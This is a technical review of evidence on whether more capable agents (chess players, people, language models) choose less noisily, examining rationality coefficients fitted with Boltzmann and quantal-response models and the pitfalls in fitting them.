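The formula for the bluffing game had a different fault. It came from an earlier description of the game and calculated the payoff as the claimed number plus a bonus for bluffing, but the real game did not pay this way. The fitted λ therefore measures how closely a model's claims followed payoffs the model never faced.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tested whether λ helped to predict choices left out of the fitting. They reduced each decision with a low number to whether the model bluffed. For GPT-4o-mini, which has the highest λ in the table, the fitted quantal-response model predicted this no better than a coin toss. Assuming that GPT-4o-mini bluffs at a fixed rate gave its actual choices a typical probability of about 70%. For all five models, the fixed rate predicted at least as well as the quantal-response model.

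For these reasons, Pechon-Elkins and Chun treat λ as a summary of how well a particular formula fits a particular model's play, and they do not compare it with human estimates. This summary may apply only to one wording of the rules. When they described the same game in drier language, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rose from 8% to at least 65%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. The rewording also displayed the range of legal claims more prominently, so the change of tone may not fully explain the rise.

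#### Empty answers that looked like strategy

The first release of the same study had a more basic problem. Pechon-Elkins and Chun limited each response to 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce). Models that reason at length before answering often used up the limit and returned nothing. The software that read the answers then filled in a default move without reporting an error.

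In the bluffing game, the default was to claim 1, which accounted for 99.5% of Kimi K2's recorded moves and 86% of GPT-5-mini's. In the prisoner's dilemma, the default was to defect, which accounted for 78% of Kimi K2's moves. The first release reported a λ of 1.10 for Kimi K2 in that game and credited the model with well-timed defections. Pechon-Elkins and Chun have retracted both findings.

An agent that always makes the same move gets a high fitted coefficient if that move happens to match the observer's idea of the best one. In a sealed-bid auction used as a control, software entered a default bid when a model failed to answer. The default was half of what the item was worth to the bidder, which is exactly the equilibrium strategy. Nearly 89% of Kimi K2's bids were defaults, so it looked like a perfect bidder even though it had mostly failed to answer.

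### The effect of decoder temperature

With language models, the person running the experiment also controls some of the randomness. A model gives each possible next token a score z, and the sampling software picks a token with probability proportional to exp(z/t), where t is the decoder temperature. If the scores for the answers "left" and "right" were proportional to the values Q of those answers, so that z = kQ, the fitted coefficient would be k/t, where k depends on the model and t is set by the experimenter.

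Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, measured the effect of decoder temperature on the λ fitted to GPT-4o-mini's answers. They described two boxes with different mixtures of red and blue balls, told the model the colour of a ball drawn from one of them, and asked which box it came from. They used 400 versions of the problem and asked each one 20 times at each of three temperatures. The fitted λ was close to infinite at temperature 0. It was 13.25 at 0.5 and 8.93 at 1.0.

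The model's training and the information it received stayed the same, so the change in λ reflects the sampling setting. Halving the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 raised λ by only about half, whereas it would have doubled under the simple rule λ = k/t. Multiplying a fitted coefficient by the decoder temperature therefore doesn't recover a fixed property of the model.

The setting with the highest λ also didn't always give the best results. With one answer per problem, GPT-4o-mini did slightly better at temperature 0. But when Huang and colleagues took a majority vote over three or five answers, the higher temperatures did better, because varied answers provide more information than identical ones.

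Pechon-Elkins and Chun collected all their main data at a decoder temperature of 1.0, which keeps the setting constant but doesn't remove its effect. They also tested Claude Haiku at four temperatures and found no clear trend in the bluffing rate, but ten games at each temperature are too few to settle much. They conclude that separating the model's preferences from the sampling would require access to the scores of individual tokens.

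### Agents who know more than the observer

Even when the units, stakes and decoder temperature are the same for two agents, the coefficients can put them in the wrong order if one agent knows something the observer doesn't.

Suppose two agents repeatedly choose between A and B. In 80% of cases A is worth 2 more than B, and in the other 20% B is worth 3 more than A. On average A is better by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1, and the observer knows only this average. The informed agent gets a private signal that shows which case it is in, and always picks the better option. The ignorant agent gets no signal and always picks A.

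The observer sees the informed agent pick A 80% of the time. With a supposed gap of 1, the formula gives

β = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.4.

The ignorant agent picks A every time, so its fitted β is infinite. But the informed agent does better, gaining an average of 1.6 per choice over always taking B, compared with 1.0 for the ignorant agent.

If the observer learns to read the signal, the order of the two agents' fitted β values reverses, even though neither agent has changed its behaviour. The informed agent now always takes what the observer recognises as the better option, so its β becomes infinite. The ignorant agent makes a serious mistake in one case out of five, and its best-fitting β drops to about 0.44.

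In the case of the commuter with a friend on the slower train, hidden information limited how high β could go, however skilled the commuter was. Here the agent's skill consists of using the hidden information, so more skill lowers β.

Chess researchers have a partial safeguard. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) estimated players' skill from their moves, using a chess engine to value the options. The engine's values are in the same unit for every player, fractions of a pawn, and a parameter fitted to each player converts them into numbers without units. The values didn't have to be perfect, but Regan and Haworth wanted them to come from an authority 200 to 400 points stronger than the player on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating system. A 200-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of about 76%, and a 400-point advantage to about 91%.

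The worked example shows why such a margin helps. If a player sees further than the engine, the engine will mark some of the player's best moves as errors, and the player's extra skill will look like noise. Regan and Haworth estimated their engine's strength at about 2650 to 2700 in the mode they ran it. By their rule, it could judge players rated up to roughly 2500, but they also applied it to groups rated 2600 and 2700. The fitted parameters still improved fairly steadily up to the top group, so the distortion may have been small. A rating gap is only a rough guide anyway, since a weaker player can occasionally understand a position that the engine misjudges.

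### The coefficient as the observer's confidence

Some roboticists accept that β depends on the observer and use that dependence. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a small drone that has to fly across a room where someone is walking. The drone's software predicts the person's path with a Boltzmann-rational model in which the person wants to reach a known spot by the shortest route. The paper interprets β as a measure of how well this model currently explains the person's movements, and calls it model confidence.

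The software keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them after every step the person takes. To simplify, suppose there are only two candidates, β = 10 and β = 0.05, and that stepping straight ahead is worth 0.5 more than stepping aside. A step aside has a probability of 0.7% under the high value and 49% under the low one, so it shifts the odds towards the low value by a factor of about 74. Each step straight ahead shifts them back by a factor of about 2, so it takes six or seven to offset one step aside. With a low β, the person's predicted positions spread out and the drone keeps further away.

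Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the drone's flight around them. They compared the updated β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, the three versions performed about equally well. In another set of walks, people went around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map. The updated version almost always kept a safe distance, did not come as close to people as either fixed version, and reached its destination sooner. When people headed for a goal that the software didn't include, all three kept similar distances, but the updated version was several seconds faster.

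*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) uses β in the same way, lowering it when a person takes actions to which the model assigned low probability. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to robots that learn what people want. In its example, someone keeps pushing a robot arm down so that it carries a cup close to the table, but the robot's software cannot represent a preference about distance from the table. None of the goals it can represent explains the pushes, so β is low for every one of those goals. This should lead the robot to learn less from the pushes, instead of adopting whichever wrong goal fits best. Bobu and colleagues note that the method can fail when a wrong goal explains the pushes fairly well, because the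 mismatch then looks like slight noise.

In Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, β belongs to a single judgement. A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced a person's choice between two answers, and the choice then gets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how steeply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice that is 10% likely to reflect a bias gets a β of 0.98, and one that is 90% likely to reflect a bias gets 0.02. Two people who answer the same trick question differently can therefore get very different coefficients. In this method β is a weight on evidence, and Horter and colleagues found that using it made the trained model less likely to prefer biased answers.

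Using the coefficient to express confidence in the model is sound, but it doesn't support the claim that more capable agents have lower effective temperatures. When the goal is known and the floor is clear, a capable walker goes straight to the goal and gets a high β. If there is coffee on the floor that the observer's model leaves out, an attentive walker goes around it and gets a low β, while one who doesn't notice it and walks straight through gets a high β. The claim holds here only when the observer's model includes whatever the more capable agent is responding to.

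The confidence reading suggests checking a fitted coefficient by keeping the agent's choices fixed and improving the observer's model. In the example with the private signal, this raised the informed agent's β from 1.4 to infinity and lowered the ignorant agent's from infinity to 0.44. A chess researcher could similarly rescore the same games with a stronger engine. If a player's coefficient rises relative to other players', some of that player's apparent noise was probably the first engine's error. The check becomes harder as agents improve, because it needs a judge who understands the task better than they do.

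## Evidence from chess players, other games and human cognition

Chess is a good test of whether stronger agents choose less noisily. Players' ratings come from the results of their games, and an engine's evaluations of the moves provide a separate estimate of each player's noise. The method therefore doesn't guarantee that higher-rated players will have lower noise estimates.

### Chess players from 1600 to 2700

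Regan and Haworth collected tournament games in which both players had ratings close to the same round number, and grouped the games by that number. The groups ran from 1600, the level of a solid club player, to 2700, which only a few dozen people held at the time. Each group had at least 5,000 moves. They left out the first eight turns of every game and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead.

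They then rescaled the engine's values, because players of every level make bigger errors when one side is well ahead. A small difference between two moves counts almost in full when the position is about level, but only a quarter as much when the player is three pawns ahead. On the new scale, losing about 0.65 of a pawn from a level position counts as half a pawn.

Let δ be the scaled loss from playing a certain move instead of the best one. Each move gets a weight

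y = exp(−(δ/s)^c),

so the best move has a weight of 1. The parameter s is in pawns and reflects how small a loss the player can detect. The parameter c reflects how consistently the player avoids moves that are detectably worse. If p₀ is the probability of the best move, a move with weight y has probability p₀^(1/y), and p₀ takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With c = 1 and probabilities simply proportional to the weights, this would be the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/s. Regan and Haworth tried proportional probabilities and found that the other conversion worked better. Their results for games from 2006 to 2009 include these four groups:

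| Rating | s | c | Plays the engine's first choice | Average scaled loss per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 42.9% | 0.137 |
| 2000 | 0.143 | 0.464 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 2400 | 0.100 | 0.492 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.3% | 0.056 |

Across the twelve rating groups, s falls with each step up in rating, except for a slight rise between 1800 and 1900. Games from the late 1970s and early 1990s give nearly the same s at each rating, so the pattern doesn't depend on one generation of players.

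The differences per move are small for such a large gap in skill. Under the Elo formula, a 2700 player should score about 99.8% against a 1600 player, yet the stronger player picks the engine's first choice only 13 percentage points more often. Small advantages add up over the dozens of moves in a game. Elite players are also far from exact maximisation, since they depart from the engine's first choice on 44% of moves. Some of those departures do little or no harm, because several moves are often about equally good, and others may be the engine's mistakes, since it was only about as strong as the players.

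#### One number is not enough

For example, suppose a player has only two moves, and one is half a scaled pawn worse. For the 1600 player, the worse move has a weight of about 0.20, so its probability is roughly p₀⁵, where p₀ is the probability of the better move. Solving p₀ + p₀⁵ = 1 gives p₀ ≈ 75.5%. For the 2700 player, the weight is about 0.077, the exponent is about 13, and p₀ ≈ 85.9%. The 1600 player therefore picks the worse move about 25% of the time, and the 2700 player about 14%.

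If the club player had the elite player's s but kept their own c, their error rate would fall to about 17%. That change accounts for roughly two-thirds of the improvement, and the elite player's higher c accounts for the rest.

The same calculation for other losses shows how far these players are from the Boltzmann formula. The last two columns give the β that would produce the same error rate:

| Scaled loss from the worse move | 1600 player picks it | 2700 player picks it | β at 1600 | β at 2700 |
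|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36.5% | 31.4% | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 24.5% | 14.1% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 1.0 | 17.8% | 6.7% | 1.5 | 2.6 |

The stronger player has the higher β in every row, which fits the claim. But β falls steeply down each column, largely because c is close to ½ instead of 1. A Boltzmann-rational player with β = 7.8 would choose a move that is a full pawn worse about once in 2,500 decisions. On the fitted curve, the 2700 player does so about once in 15. Strong players therefore make serious blunders far more often than how they choose between close moves would suggest.

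A single coefficient therefore depends on the positions as well as the player. The elite player's β is 3.6 when the worse move loses half a pawn, lower than the club player's 5.5 when the worse move loses a tenth of a pawn. Comparing the two players with one β each would require similar positions for both.

Regan and Haworth's fitting results also suggest that the model is only an approximation. When they chose values for the model's two parameters that made the observed moves most likely, the fitted model badly mispredicted the average loss and the rate of agreement with the engine. They instead used values that matched the overall frequencies of better and worse moves.

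Some of what the model treats as noise may also come from shallow search. When the engine rated two moves equal at full depth, players more often chose the one it listed first, and Regan and Haworth suspected this move had looked better at lower depths. They proposed a larger model that also uses the engine's shallower evaluations, and expected stronger players to give more weight to the deeper ones. The larger model would attribute part of these players' skill to planning.

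### Connect Four players made from a perfect solver

The chess data show that noise falls as skill rises, but they can't show whether less noise alone would make a weak player strong. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, built Connect Four players for which less noise was enough. Connect Four is simple enough for a program to solve completely. Their solver scores a winning move as 42 minus the number of turns until the win, assuming perfect play, and gives a losing move the same score with a minus sign.

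Neumann and Gros put these scores into the Boltzmann formula. By varying only the temperature, they produced players that covered the whole range of strength among the agents they had trained with AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself and guides a search through possible moves. The weakest of those agents was almost 1,200 rating points below perfect play.

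So lowering the temperature is enough to turn a random player into a perfect one if the player already knows what every move is worth. The experiment doesn't show that real players improve this way. Neumann and Gros built these players as opponents to check their trained agents' ratings, and they warned that using a single strategy for all the opponents could bias the results.

The solver-based players' mistakes are also unusually well ordered, in that worse mistakes are rarer. Suppose one move wins in 10 turns, another wins in 14, and a third loses in 10. Their scores are 32, 28 and −32. At a temperature of 10, the player chooses the fastest win 1.5 times as often as the slower one, but 600 times as often as the losing move. It may take longer than necessary to win, but it seldom chooses a losing move. By contrast, a human beginner who overlooks a threat loses the game immediately, however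 little randomness there is in the beginner's choices.

All the trained agents picked their moves in matches at the same temperature, 0.25, so the differences in strength came from how well their networks and searches evaluated the position rather than from a lower temperature.

Neumann and Gros also compared the networks' predictions with the solver's answers. Larger networks came closer to perfect move choice, but all remained far from it, and the smaller ones did worse than giving every legal move the same probability. The accuracy of these predictions predicted playing strength poorly. This doesn't rule out a lower effective temperature in real games, because the test left out the search and used positions from random play, which good players would seldom reach.

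### Cognitive ability and decision errors

Several experiments have found that people who score higher on cognitive tests are more willing to take risks with money. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) argue in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* that this difference may reflect noise in people's choices rather than their attitudes to risk.

These experiments typically use a list of decisions. Each row offers a safer and a riskier lottery, and the riskier one gets better from row to row. On the first of Andersson and colleagues' two lists, someone who cares only about the average payoff should choose the safer lottery in the first two rows and the riskier one in the other eight. Now suppose that in each row, with probability e, this person picks at random. The expected number of safe choices is

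2(1 − e/2) + 8(e/2) = 2 + 3e,

so an error-prone person looks more cautious than a careful one with the same preferences. A list with a later switching point can have the opposite effect. Someone cautious enough to want seven safe choices out of ten would make 7 − 2e on average, and so would look bolder.

Andersson and colleagues gave one list of each kind to a broad sample of Danish adults, who also took a 20-question test of completing visual patterns. In the working-paper version, 1,756 people gave usable answers on the first list and 1,142 on the second. People with higher test scores made fewer safe choices on the first list (correlation −0.07) and more on the second (correlation 0.11). A real link between ability and caution should have produced correlations with the same sign on both lists.

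These correlations are small, but they measure only the bias that noise causes. To estimate the noise itself, Andersson and colleagues fitted a random utility model with normally distributed errors to 27,920 choices. They measured the errors relative to the gap in utility between the best and worst prizes in each decision, which partly solves the problem of units. The noise parameter was about 0.23 across the sample and fell by 0.009, or about 4%, for each extra test question a person answered correctly. Once noise could vary between people, risk aversion was not significantly related to the test score. The results were similar when they used a choice rule based on Luce's instead of normal errors, and when they added a constant chance of picking at random.

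Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, looked for the same effect across the literature by pooling 62 correlations from 30 studies with 18,422 participants. The overall correlation between cognitive ability and risk aversion was −0.03 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.02), so there was no clear link.

The correlations depended on the design of the task. On tasks where random answers look cautious, they averaged −0.10, as expected if less able people answer more randomly. On balanced tasks the average was 0.02. On tasks where random answers look bold it was only 0.01, although the same explanation predicts a clearly positive figure. The simple averages therefore support only half of the prediction. In the regression, the measure of task bias has a coefficient of −0.26 (interval −0.31 to −0.21), and no other task feature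 has a clear effect. The paper describes the direction of this measure inconsistently, so the coefficient is harder to interpret than the averages.

The meta-analysis infers errors from the pattern of correlations instead of counting them, but it cites one result that is more direct. In an experiment with 672 students in Zurich, those who solved more pattern problems were less likely to switch back and forth between the options on a list (correlation −0.21). Such switching is hard to explain as a preference.

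It is less clear which kind of error becomes rarer with ability. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues assume that a person errs with the same probability in every row, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person would err less often when more was at stake. More able people might make fewer errors because their attention lapses less often or because they are more sensitive to differences in value. In either case, fitting β to their choices would probably give a higher estimate.

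### Noise from childhood to adulthood

People also tend to choose less noisily as they grow up. *Developmental Changes in Learning*, a review by Bolenz, Reiter and Eppinger (2017), describes two studies in which adolescents had higher fitted temperatures than adults. The review adds that the usual tasks can't distinguish random choice from deliberate exploration, so a high temperature could reflect either.

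Scholz, Waltmann and colleagues (2024), in *Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood*, asked whether the fall in noise explains why adults do better. Their 93 participants, aged 12 to 42, played three learning games. In the main one, they had to learn whether to press the left button, the right button or neither when they saw each symbol. The feedback was reliable 80% of the time. Older participants were more accurate and had higher values of a parameter that multiplies the effect of good outcomes and works much like β. Both correlations with age were 0.24. The parameter statistically accounted for about 84% of the relationship between age and accuracy.

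That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the parameter and the accuracy score come from the same choices. Someone who answers erratically will almost automatically do badly and get a noisy fit. Scholz and colleagues have better evidence from a second game, in which the better option changes partway through. The noise parameter from the first game accounted for 37% of the relationship between age and a measure comparing accuracy before and after the change, and for 26% of older participants' lower tendency to switch after a bad outcome. People who were noisy in one of the three games tended to be noisy in the others, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.52. Learning rates, which describe how fast people update their estimates, showed no such consistency.

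However, the model has a second parameter, for the effect of bad outcomes, that did not change with age. People with higher values of this parameter, which the model treats as less noise, tended to perform worse in both games. This is probably because a fifth of the feedback was misleading, so someone who reacts strongly to every bad outcome will abandon good options.

Neil, Valton and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating a varying reward environment in childhood and adolescence*, found the opposite trend in a younger group. Children aged 8 to 16 repeatedly chose between two pirates' treasure chests, only one of which held coins. Temperature rose by 0.04 a year among the 121 children in the main analysis (p = 0.03), although the researchers had expected it to fall with age. The trend was no longer significant (p = 0.08) across all 229 children, who had done the stable and changeable parts of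 the task in different orders. The researchers suggest that exploration may increase in early adolescence and decline later, which earlier studies could have missed because most of them compared adolescents with adults.

The game's design allows another explanation. Each chest carried a flag showing how many coins it would pay if it won, and the two numbers always added up to 100. When the red chest wins 75% of the time, the blue chest still has the higher average payoff whenever its flag shows more than 75 coins. An older child who noticed this would sometimes choose the chest less likely to win because its average payoff was higher. A model that tracked only how often each chest won would treat those choices as noise, as the observer in the earlier example did with the agent who had a private signal. This explanation is a conjecture, but a rising temperature need not mean that children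 get worse at choosing.

### Practice

Game theorists sometimes define skill in a way that assumes more capable players are less noisy. Stragliotto and Rampal (2023), for instance, treat a player's skill as a lack of noise in responding to others. If that is right, λ, their name for β, should rise as people practise a game.

McKelvey and Palfrey expected λ to rise with experience, because players who repeatedly see the results of their choices should estimate the payoffs more precisely (quoted in Compte, 2023). *Doing statistical game theory*, a computer notebook that reworks examples from their paper, shows such a rise in one experiment with a lopsided version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The estimated λ was 1.57 in an earlier block of rounds, 3.31 in rounds 33 to 48, and practically infinite in rounds 49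 to 52.

The last estimate rests on only four rounds. An infinite λ means that the observed frequencies matched the equilibrium, not that players had settled on a single move. In this game's equilibrium, each player mixes moves in proportions that make the opponent's two options equally good. Even an infinitely precise player can vary between equally good options, so λ can rise a long way while play stays about as varied as before.

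In the centipede game, two players take turns either to end the game or to pass and let the prizes grow. Westveld and Hoff (2010) found that a quantal response model fitted students' choices in this game better when the size of their errors could change as they gained experience.

Practice doesn't always bring play closer to equilibrium, though. Compte argues that play can become unstable as players grow more precise, because each player reacts more strongly to small changes in what the others do. The drivers' responses to a traffic forecast also became unstable once β passed 4.

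### The range of skill that the evidence covers

There is good evidence for premise 1 of the argument, that more capable agents make fewer mistakes, in chess players rated 1600 to 2700 and in adults across the ordinary range of cognitive ability. The chess data also support step 3 within that rating range, since stronger players have a higher β when the loss at stake is the same. The evidence for premise 2 is weaker. The chess players' mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula closely, and in the lottery experiments, noise in judging values is hard to distinguish from lapses of attention.

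Step 4, the move to exact maximisation, depends on how s changes at ratings above 2700. In the chess data, s falls by about 0.008 for every 100 rating points. If it kept falling in a straight line, it would reach zero at a rating of around 3700, and players at that level would always choose the best move. If it fell by the same percentage every 100 points, it would still be about 0.04 at 3700 and never reach zero. The straight line fits the middle ratings somewhat better, but Regan and Haworth have no data above 2700.

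## Whether more capable language models choose less noisily

Stronger chess players choose their moves less noisily than weaker ones. Whether the same is true of more capable language models is harder to settle, partly because researchers use "noise" and "coherence" to mean several different things. Some check whether a model's stated preferences agree with one another. Others track policy entropy, the spread of the model's probabilities for what to write next. Others measure how much of a model's error varies from one attempt to the next.

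These quantities can come apart completely. Suppose we put the same question to three models many times:

| What the model does | Policy entropy | How often it errs | Share of its errors that vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right answer in ten equally likely wordings | 2.3 | never | no errors to measure |
| Gives the same wrong answer in the same words | 0 | always | 0% |
| Gives the right answer 70% of the time and each of three wrong answers 10% of the time | 0.9 | 30% | 100% |

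The model with the highest entropy makes no mistakes, while the one with zero entropy is always wrong. The rationality coefficient, β, is distinct from all of these measures and describes how steeply an option's probability rises with its value.

### Consistency of stated preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. Each pair appeared in both orders, and most experiments repeated every prompt ten times at a decoder temperature of 1. Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a random utility model in which every outcome has its own average value μ and its own amount of normally distributed noise σ:

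P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

They measured capability by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Models with higher scores gave more one-sided answers, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. They also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, while the largest models did so in less than 1%. With three evenly spaced options, a Boltzmann-rational agent has a cycle rate of about 1% when it picks the better of two neighbouring options about 93% of the time, so the result suggests a fairly low temperature but not exact maximisation.

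These findings don't directly imply a higher β. Mazeika and colleagues scored the fit only by which option a model chose more often, so a model that chooses an option 55% of the time can score as well as one that chooses it 95% of the time. The finding about one-sided answers is closer to β, but it has the problem of scale that Pitis stressed, because nobody can say how much utility a language model should assign to an option such as a kayak.

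Some of the apparent noise wasn't random. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over the two orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split, which counts as noise in the fitted model. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the habit expresses indifference, since averaging makes the utilities predict other choices much better. They also found that the habit is rarer in larger models, so part of the fall in measured noise comes from the decline of this habit rather than from less random choices.

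### Several rankings in one model

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open-weight models, including two released in 2026, Gemma 4 31B (31 billion parameters) and Qwen 3.6 35B (35 billion). The models compared every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which American city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life.

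Their test relies on a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks i over j 70% of the time and j over k 80% of the time, the condition requires it to pick i over k at least as often as the larger of those figures, 80%. The Boltzmann formula predicts a specific figure of about 90%, which comes from multiplying the odds, 7 to 3 and 4 to 1. But the weaker condition holds for any model with a single ranking and independent noise of the same kind on every item, whatever the shape of the noise.

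With limited data, some violations will occur by chance. To allow for this, Chawla and colleagues scored each item by its average rate of winning and found the best-fitting curve on which a larger gap in scores never lowers the probability of winning. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from that curve. The real answers nearly always contained larger violations than the simulated ones, even when they looked at one prompt wording and one order of presentation at a time.

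This result doesn't by itself refute the model that Mazeika and colleagues used. In that model, each outcome has its own amount of noise, so a single noisy ranking can produce a severe violation. If two options have average values of 1.0 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a third has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, the agent almost always picks the first over the second but picks the first over the third only 63% of the time.

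Even when noise is unequal, majority choices can't form a cycle, because the majority always favours the option with the higher average value. Chawla and colleagues found such a cycle in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The model usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Unless that pattern is a sampling accident, no single set of average values explains it.

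#### How a mixture of rankings can look like noise

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several rankings and draws on one of them each time it answers. In their formula, the model uses ranking k with probability π(k). It then either tosses a coin, with probability α(k), or follows the two-option Boltzmann rule with that ranking's scores θ:

P(i over j) = Σ π(k) [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + exp(θ(j,k) − θ(i,k)))].

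A mixture of rankings can make a model's choices look random even if the model follows each ranking without error. Suppose a model draws one of three equally likely rankings, A–B–C, B–C–A or C–A–B, and always follows the one it draws, so that β is infinite within each ranking. It then picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. The single set of values that best fits these choices gives all three options the same value, so an observer who fits the Boltzmann formula finds no sensitivity to value.

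When Chawla and colleagues hid some of the pairs during fitting, the mixture usually predicted them at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. In the mixture fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices about city populations, two rankings with a combined weight of 41% put Denver third, almost level with New York, while the dominant ranking put it 41st. Denver is actually 19th. With a single noisy ranking, this disagreement would have looked like random error around a middling estimate.

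The number of rankings didn't fall reliably in the newer models. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the moral dilemmas and the two factual tasks, but about three for the jokes. Qwen 3.6 35B needed about three for the moral dilemmas. The violations of strong stochastic transitivity, beyond what the simulations produced, give a similar picture:

| Model | Jokes | Moral dilemmas | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|
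| Gemma 3 12B | 0.028 | 0.086 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.017 | 0.086 | below 0.001 |

The newer and larger model has smaller violations in five of the six comparisons. The exception is the Qwen pair on the moral dilemmas, where the newer and larger model's violations are more than twice as large.

The figures in the table measure how badly a single noisy ranking describes each model, which matters here because fitting β means assuming that such a ranking does describe the model. They don't rank the models by noise, because neither a model that answered entirely at random nor an exact maximiser would show any excess violations.

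### Sensitivity measured from token probabilities

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) came closer to measuring β itself. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

Buchanan and Foster point out that sampling a token is exactly a random utility model, in which the token scores are the values and the decoder temperature sets the scale of the Gumbel noise. For the open-weight models, they could read the scores directly instead of inferring them from choices, so the decoder temperature didn't affect their estimates. For the proprietary models, they sampled repeated answers at temperature 1.

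They assumed that the score of an answer is κV plus a constant, where V is the value of the portfolio:

V = expected return − a × (standard deviation² + expected return²).

The parameter a measures aversion to risk. At a decoder temperature of 1, κ is the rationality coefficient, with value in percentage points of return. Because the models all faced the same kind of payoff, their coefficients are at least in the same units. Buchanan and Foster also swapped the positions of the portfolios to cancel any liking for one letter. The last column below converts their estimates into choice probabilities:

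| Model | κ | Picks the portfolio worth one point more |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 54% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 58% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 65% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 56% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.488 | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 59% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 60% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.284 | 57% |

In all three open-weight families, the larger model has the higher coefficient. This is the most direct support among language models for the claim that more capable models choose less noisily, although Gemma 4 differs from Gemma 2 in much more than size. The pattern is reversed in the proprietary models. The difference is within sampling error for GPT-4o and its smaller version, but not for the two Claude models.

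The figure for Claude 4.6 Sonnet may be lower partly because the formula describes its preferences poorly. The formula fits Sonnet's choices less well than Haiku's, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit) of 0.43 against 0.63. If a model's choices depend on something the formula leaves out, they will look noisy, just as the choices of the agent with a private signal did. The ban on reasoning is another limitation, because much of recent models' capability comes from reasoning before they answer.

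#### A high coefficient also amplifies distortions

All twelve models put more probability on a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever one was available. When the options were identical, Gemma 4 31B and Claude 4.6 Sonnet picked the same position almost every time, whereas a Boltzmann-rational agent would split its choices evenly. Their consistency in that case did not reflect any difference in value between the options.

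Buchanan and Foster also added a third portfolio that was worse than both others. Under the Boltzmann formula, this should not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Gemma 4 did worst on this test, with an average score that corresponds to the odds shifting by a factor of about 15. Llama 3.1 8B did best, with an average score that corresponds to a factor of about 1.2.

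However, part of that difference comes from κ. Dividing the logarithm of each shift by the model's κ converts it to percentage points of return. By this measure, the irrelevant portfolio moved Gemma 4's relative valuation by about 1.8 points and Llama's by about 4.1. Llama's values were more distorted, but its choices responded so weakly to value that the distortion barely affected them. A high κ makes an agent respond more strongly to its valuation errors as well as to real differences in value.

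### Policy entropy during training

Developers watch policy entropy, the average entropy of a model's next-token probabilities, more closely than any other measure. It usually falls during reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming problems, where software can check the answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring.

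Cui and colleagues found in 2025 that performance tends to rise as entropy falls. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives their empirical formula as

R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. Since H can't go below zero, the formula implies a ceiling of b − a. If it applied to the search agent, the fall to 0.070 would already have used up about two-thirds of the gain available from the starting point.

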